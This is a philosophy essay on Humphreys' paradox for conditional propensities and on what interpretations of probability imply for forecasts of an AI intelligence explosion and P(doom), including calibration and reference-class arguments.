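The second reply is better. On Miller's reading, Pr(T | I) is only a ratio between two propensities of the initial situation and does not represent any effect of reaching the mirror on the photon's prospects. Humphreys says this amounts to holding that "there are conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities". This reading keeps the probability calculus, but the conditional values no longer measure how strongly one event tends to bring about another.

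A defender of Miller can recover most of what is missing. Propensities change as the situation changes, and once the photon is at the mirror, the new situation has an unconditional propensity of 0.5 to let it through. The defender can then treat the mirror's contribution as a fact about this later situation, but can't treat the conditional probability itself as the strength of a cause.

Humphreys also considers three other readings of conditional propensities and argues that none of them fits the probability calculus. The photon example and two successive tosses of a fair coin show how the readings differ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the earlier event given the later one is 1 for the photon and 1/2 for the coin tosses.

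| What the inverse propensity measures | Photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through | First toss landed heads, given that the second did |
|---|---|---|
| The initial situation's tendency to produce both events (Miller) | 1 | 1/2 |
| A tendency that changes step by step, so that later events come too late | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| The tendency as it stands once the later event has happened | 1 | 0 or 1 |
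| The causal influence of the later event on the earlier one | 0 | 0 |

Only Miller's reading agrees with Bayes' theorem in both cases, and it does so because it calculates the value in the same way.

### The long-run reply

Gillies avoids the contradiction by reading conditional propensities as tendencies to produce frequencies. In an example he takes from John Earman and Salmon, two machines make frisbees. The first makes 800 a day, of which 1% are defective, and the second makes 200, of which 2% are defective. That is eight defective frisbees from the first and four from the second, so the probability that a defective one came from the first is 2/3.

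It sounds absurd to say that a frisbee has a propensity of 2/3 to have come from a certain machine, so Gillies attributes the propensity to a daily routine instead. Someone picks one frisbee at random from each day's output and ignores the days when it is not defective. Over a long run, that machine will have made about two thirds of the remaining frisbees. The same treatment makes Pr(I | T) equal to 1 for the photons. Frequencies have no causal direction, so Bayes' theorem can invert these conditional probabilities without reversing cause and effect.

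Humphreys objects that this makes propensities depend on a reference class again, which they were supposed to avoid. He is right, but Gillies had already accepted that dependence when he denied that a particular man has an objective probability of dying this year. The objection matters only to people who want single-case propensities. Milne likewise concluded from his own argument that conditional probabilities are a reason to prefer long-run propensities.

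Suárez thinks the problem still arises. In most years he flies to North America in the spring. He puts the probability of a trip given that it is spring at 0.9, the probability of spring at 1/4 and the overall probability of a trip at 0.4. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of about 0.56 that it is spring, given that he flies. Something about the North American spring causes his trips, but they have no effect on whether it is spring. Because he travels during spring and not after it, the asymmetry comes from causation and not simply from the order of events.

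The example is awkward for anyone who says that the condition in a conditional probability has a propensity to produce the outcome. Gillies can avoid this claim by taking 0.56 as the share of trips that fall in spring when the same yearly routine repeats, and attributing the tendency to the routine.

### Changing the axioms

Humphreys blamed the probability calculus for the paradox, and in 1985 he tentatively suggested that the calculus is a contingent theory, which may be false of some chance phenomena. James Fetzer and Donald Nute had already worked out a replacement, a "probabilistic causal calculus" that Fetzer published in 1981. Gillies compares such systems to non-Euclidean geometry, which gives up one of Euclid's postulates and keeps most of the rest.

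Del Santo and Gisin take this route for physics. They hold that Bayes' theorem applies to the statistics of measurements but not to the propensities that cause those statistics. They cite quantum mechanics as support, since statistics from different kinds of quantum measurement need not fit into a single set of probabilities that obeys Kolmogorov's axioms. But they also require propensities to lie between 0 and 1 and to satisfy the law of large numbers, because otherwise no experiment could estimate them. The usual proof of that law treats the value for each trial as a probability, so anyone who gives up the standard calculus for propensities has to derive the law another way rather than just require it.

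A less drastic change is to adopt the axioms that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in 1955. In Kolmogorov's system a conditional probability is a ratio of unconditional ones, so if two events both have probabilities above zero, each has a probability given the other. Rényi took conditional probability as basic and included a list of the events that can serve as conditions. Every event has a probability given each event on the list. A propensity theorist can include "the photon reaches the mirror" and leave out "the photon passes through", so that Pr(T | I) is 0.5 and Pr(I | T) has no value.

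Humphreys denies that inverse propensities are meaningless. He says we can perfectly well ask about a man's propensity to have met a carrier of influenza given that he later falls ill. But a question can be intelligible even if the quantity it asks about doesn't exist, as Humphreys allows, and an appeal to Rényi's axioms requires only that the quantity not exist.

Lyon (2014), in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, agrees that these axioms solve the original problem, provided that no propensities are directed backwards in time. They solve Milne's problem in a similar way. But Lyon objects that both are special cases of a wider problem. Many pairs of events have no propensity relation in either direction, yet Kolmogorov's axioms, Rényi's and a set that Popper devised all sometimes give them conditional probabilities. Suppose that someone tosses a coin in Tokyo while the photon is in flight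 in Geneva. If a Rényi system has the toss among its events and the photon's arrival among its conditions, it must contain a probability of heads given that the photon arrives, even though the arrival has no tendency to produce heads.

Miller could accept a value of 1/2 here, because on his reading it expresses only what the whole situation tends to produce, but this value is a problem for anyone who thinks that a conditional propensity measures what the condition contributes. *A note on probability and Hilbert's VI problem* (2015) proposes a more permissive formalism, called "probability environments", in which the problematic values can stay undefined even in Lyon's extended cases. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't explain which values propensities should have or why the others are undefined.

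### Propensities as the source of probabilities

Suárez keeps Kolmogorov's axioms but denies that propensities are probabilities. Two events can be statistically dependent when neither influences the other, so independence may hold for propensities but fail for the corresponding probabilities. On this view, the numbers 0.8 and 1 measure different things.

Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, develops this into a positive account. A propensity is a property of an object or arrangement, and it shows itself in chances, which do obey the axioms. The fairness of a coin, for example, shows itself in a chance of 1/2 for heads. Suárez writes the propensity as a subscript,

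P_fair(heads) = 1/2,

and not as a condition to the right of the stroke. The fairness of the coin is not one of the possible results of tossing it, so the toss gives it no chance of its own, and Bayes' theorem has nothing to turn around. *Propensities and pragmatism*, an earlier paper by Suárez, presents this separation as a return to Peirce's idea of the die's "would-be".

Milne had made part of the point in 1986. Popper nearly always wrote propensities as probabilities conditional on the generating conditions. Milne called this a non sequitur, because probabilities can depend on how someone throws a die without the throw being an event in the same probability space as rolling a six. Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, uses a similar notation to diagnose the photon case. Humphreys's independence assumption concerns what different set-ups tend to produce, while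 McCurdy's value of 1 is an ordinary ratio within one set-up. Both can be true, and they seem to contradict each other only because both are written with the same conditional stroke.

The subscript also explains why the two dice seemed puzzling. If the arrangement is the throwing of the rigged die, the rigging is part of the arrangement and not an outcome that has a chance. If the arrangement includes the random choice of a die, that choice is an outcome, and the chance that the rigged die was chosen, given a three, is 3/5. This is a legitimate conditional chance, and we can accept it without saying that the three had a tendency to have come from the rigged die.

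Suárez's reply is the most convincing, but it makes propensities only explain probabilities, whereas Popper offered them as an interpretation of probability. It also doesn't fully explain how a propensity gives rise to a chance. Suárez describes the relation as a kind of explanatory grounding and leaves open what chances are. Mellor likewise distinguished the coin's bias from the chances that display it, and Glynn's doubt about whether the bias adds anything also applies to Suárez's account.

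### One notion or two?

David Lewis argued in 1980 that chances, whatever they turn out to be, must obey the probability axioms. Under the Principal Principle, known chances fix rational credences. Rational credences obey the axioms, so the chances that fix them must too.

Suppose that a bettor adopts the conflicting values for the photon as her credences, 0.40 that it will pass through the mirror and 0.32 that it will reach the mirror and pass through. She will pay 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if the photon passes through, and will sell for 0.32 a ticket worth 1 if it reaches the mirror and passes through. A photon can't pass through the mirror without reaching it, so the two tickets pay out in exactly the same cases and she loses 0.08 whatever happens.

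Humphreys does not accept that facts about the world must conform to rules for belief, although he concedes that a gambler who ignores how the world is may be ruined. His objection has some force, because Lewis's argument applies only to a quantity that guides credence as the Principal Principle describes, and the strength of a causal tendency might not do so. For example, someone who learns that the photon passed through should be certain that it reached the mirror, even if the source's tendency to send it there was only 0.8.

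In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek describes a tension between two roles of propensities. They are supposed to guide credence, which seems to require them to obey the probability calculus, and to measure causal tendencies, which seems to prevent them from obeying it. He suggests that there may be two kinds of propensity. One would be closely tied to frequencies and rational credence and obey the axioms, while the other would be causal and behave differently.

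The photon example supports this suggestion, since 1 and 0.8 are sensible answers to different questions. But the division is a problem for Popper's followers, who wanted a single physical quantity that produces outcomes, explains frequencies and guides people's expectations. If there are two quantities, an argument that causal tendencies exist no longer shows that they have the numerical values credences should match. That would need a separate argument.

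The paradox is less of a problem for unconditional propensities. Gillies and Milne would give up single-case propensities altogether, but Humphreys would not. He assumes that the source can have a propensity of 0.8 to send its next photon to the mirror. His contradiction arises only for the propensity of that event given a later one, and a claim about a single future event need not include such a condition.

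## What propensities imply for forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasts of AI often give a probability to the first occurrence of an event, which cannot be repeated. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast discussion in which two researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and the improved systems then do it faster. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a probability of about 20% to an explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. Such an explosion would be one route to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

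There has never been an intelligence explosion, so neither number is an observed frequency. In the discussion, Erdil speaks of "credence" and gives 10–20% for the next three years. Those three years run to November 2029, eleven months past the deadline in Patel's summary, so the two forecasts are for slightly different events.

### What the 20% could be about

On Gillies's long-run theory, the explosion has no objective probability, because no repeatable conditions produce such events at a stable rate. Erdil can still have a credence of 0.2, just as an insurer can have a credence that a particular man of 60 will die this year, though the insurer has death rates to start from.

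On the single-case view of Miller and the later Popper, the present state of the world has a propensity to develop into one with an explosion before 2029. Nobody knows the value of this propensity, and it can change. A treaty that slowed AI research would lower it, for example. This makes revised forecasts hard to interpret. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) lists an interview from April of that year in which Erdil had timelines of 2045 or later, whereas Patel now gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. The propensity for early automation may have risen in those nineteen months, or Erdil may have learned that it was higher all along.

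Subjectivists, who take probability to be only credence, need no propensity here. They require credences to be coherent, which rules out some combinations of forecasts. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests asking people who call any unprecedented event 50/50 for several probabilities at once. If they give the first intelligence explosion a 50% probability of coming in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, their probabilities add up to 150%. But Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% can both belong to coherent sets of credences, so subjectivists also judge credences by accuracy, meaning how close they come to what happens.

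### Forecasting with an unknown chance

A forecaster who believes in single-case chances can give a probability without knowing the chance. Under the Principal Principle, a forecaster who knew the chance would adopt it as their credence, and one who doesn't know it should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, derives the same result for experts. If you would adopt an expert's probability on learning it, your probability now must equal your expectation of the expert's probability.

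Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that shortages of computing power would choke the feedback loop, leaving the explosion a chance of only 0.05. The remaining credence of 0.2 is that the shortages would not matter much, in which case the chance is 0.6. The forecast is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16.

This forecaster is certain that the chance is not 0.16, so even someone who thinks the event has a true probability would be mistaken to ask whether it is 0.16.

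Now suppose that experiments give a result four times as probable if the shortages don't matter much as if they do. By Bayes' theorem the two hypotheses become equally credible, and the forecast rises to

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325.

The chance need not have changed. A second forecaster who was sure from the start that the chance was exactly 0.16 would initially have offered the same odds on the explosion as the first, but would have had no reason to change them after the experiments.

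If the world is deterministic, the only single-case chances are 0 and 1, and a forecast of 0.16 is the forecaster's credence that the chance is 1. The forecast can still be useful, because nobody has the information needed to determine whether the chance is 0 or 1.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the explosion has a propensity. A subjectivist can read 0.05 and 0.6 as the credences the forecaster would have after learning whether the shortages matter, and get the same 0.16 and 0.325.

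### Could the outcome show that the forecast was wrong?

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) objects that "P(doom)", the probability someone gives that AI will wipe out humanity, describes the speaker and not the world. A P(doom) of 30% is consistent with AI going well or badly, so neither outcome could show that it was wrong. *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with John Graunt's 1662 calculation that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, a figure anyone could check against the parish records.

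Part of the complaint is that P(doom) has no settlement date. This doesn't apply to Erdil's forecast, because people will probably be around at the start of 2029 to see whether the explosion has happened, though they may disagree about whether some burst of progress counts as one.

An outcome can favour one forecaster over another even though neither outcome would refute the 20%. Kokotajlo gave the explosion more than 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, while Erdil gave its absence more than 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. The outcome would also change the forecaster's credences in the two hypotheses about shortages. The credence that the chance had been 0.6 would rise from 0.2 to 0.75 if an explosion happened before 2029, and fall to about 0.1 if it didn't.

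Propensities face the same objection, since a single outcome can't refute a propensity of 0.2 any more than it can refute Erdil's credence. Cosmos Institute has a stronger case when it complains that no tested model leads from laboratory findings about AI to a probability of extinction. There is no tested model for the date of an intelligence explosion either, so the 20% lacks the support that a tested law gives to a radium atom's probability of decay.

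### Popper against predicting discoveries

Popper himself objected to the kind of forecast Erdil makes. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict that growth, he wrote, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

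Vaden Masrani extends this to probabilities in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, arguing that giving an event an unconditional probability of 10% would require a distribution over events that nobody yet knows about. Masrani and Ben Chugg also argued against assigning such probabilities in *Is P(doom) meaningful*, a debate with Liron Shapira.

The argument works against predicting the content of a discovery, but it is much weaker against predicting that a discovery will happen. A person can be fairly confident that a locksmith will open a safe by noon without knowing the combination. Erdil's forecast likewise assigns probabilities to only two outcomes, an explosion before 2029 or none, and making it doesn't require knowing which discoveries would lead to an explosion. Not knowing them is a good reason to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, but it doesn't rule out assigning a probability.

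Popper also said he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. That limit doesn't help much with forecasting AI research, which consists of the growth of knowledge. But Popper's two views of 1957 are compatible, because an intelligence explosion may have a propensity even if nobody can calculate it.

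Masrani makes a further argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, written partly in reply to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel had said that predicting misaligned AI is harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but not a different kind of problem. Masrani answers that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere, while AI predictions rest on trends, which don't continue indefinitely. For example, a child who grows a foot in the first year and two feet in the second will not keep growing at that rate.

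This is a good warning against extrapolating a trend forever, but a forecaster can allow for the trend to end, as the hypothesis about shortages does. The contrast with climate is also less sharp than Masrani makes it, because the temperature in 2100 depends on future emissions, which depend on what people will learn about making cheap solar panels or batteries.

### Ignorance and belief

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. Lohn imagines a die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You could give three different numbers for the next roll:

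| Measure | What it counts | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The faces known to have a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | The share of stars among the faces seen | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | The faces that could have a star | 4/6 |

Lohn applies the same idea to experts by splitting their opinion into certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A forecast of 20% could then come from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete (0.2, 0.8 and 0) or from one who thinks there is hardly any (0.01, 0.04 and 0.95). The plausibility of the event, which is the first number plus the third, is 0.2 for the first expert and 0.96 for the second.

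A government would want to know which of these an expert meant, but ordinary probability can express much of the difference. The die's chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the hidden faces, so Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest possible chances. If you have a credence of 1/3 in a star on each hidden face, the expected chance is 1/3. A forecaster who reports the range of possible chances as well as the average also conveys their uncertainty about the chance. Lohn would reply, fairly, that spreading credence over the range often imposes structure the evidence doesn't justify.

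Belief and Plausibility depend heavily on how an analyst combines opinions, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one popular rule makes both numbers 0.042, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

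### Reference classes and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class of similar past cases. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and conclude that none helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They object to basing policy on numbers with so little support, but they accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestone is clear. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

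Cosmos Institute cites Alan Hájek's argument that every interpretation of probability, not just frequentism, faces the reference class problem. An intelligence explosion can be described as a new technology, a speed-up in research and perhaps a second industrial revolution, and each description suggests a different probability. A subjectivist can't work out from coherence alone which past cases should count. A believer in single-case propensities can say that the world's present situation fixes one value, but still has to choose among the same past cases to estimate it.

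Masrani also asks what credences could correlate with if there are no objective probabilities for the long-term future. Dawid's answer is outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability happen. The events can be of entirely different kinds, and we need not assume that any of them had a true probability. According to Cosmos Institute, some "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, pass this test. Events they give a 17% probability, such as ceasefires, happen about 17% of the time, even though no particular ceasefire can be repeated.

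Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Dawid therefore also requires forecasts to match the frequencies within any group of cases that could be picked out beforehand using the forecaster's information, such as odd-numbered days. Any two forecasters who use the same information and keep passing this stricter test must come to agree on individual cases in the long run. The probability they agree on still depends on that information, and too few forecasts will be resolved before 2029 to guarantee agreement by then.

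Questions about AI are one such group, and the superforecasters did badly on them. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that the superforecasters and the experts had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. One mistaken view about the pace of AI could have produced all four misses, so they are not independent, but they are a reason not to assume that skill at forecasting ceasefires carries over to AI.

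They don't show that 20% is too low. Forecasts of AI that could replace human workers have sometimes been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent revisions have mostly moved towards earlier dates. Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it should arrive by 2030. Revisions like this are evidence about what forecasters have learned, but they aren't evidence of accuracy until the dates pass.

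Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that we could never tell from a track record that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different events whose "true" probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

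The test doesn't require single events to have true probabilities, although it seems to, and it works even if every outcome is settled in advance. It requires only that, for each probability p, a proportion p of the events to which F gives that probability happen, and that someone draws the events to be scored at random.

The test also does not show that exaggeration is undetectable. It requires so many forecasts because it averages G's few bad forecasts with many good ones. Exaggeration would be much easier to detect by looking only at the events to which G gives 1%. If there are 2,000 of them, G's forecasts imply about 20 occurrences, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions only about 10 will happen. If 1% were right for each event and the events were independent, the probability of 10 or fewer occurrences would be about 1%. The obstacle with extinction is that nobody has 2,000 comparable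 events, which is the reference class problem again.

This difficulty hardly affects Erdil's 20%, which is not a tiny probability. The draft essay *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* notes that the research on superforecasters tested forecasts of near-term events with probabilities of roughly 5% to 95%. Erdil's number falls within that range, but the event he is forecasting is much less like those events than another ceasefire would be. A track record on AI questions would be better evidence than one on ceasefires, especially if it included questions about the feedback loop itself, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research when the supply of computing power stays fixed. Many such questions could have answers before 2029.
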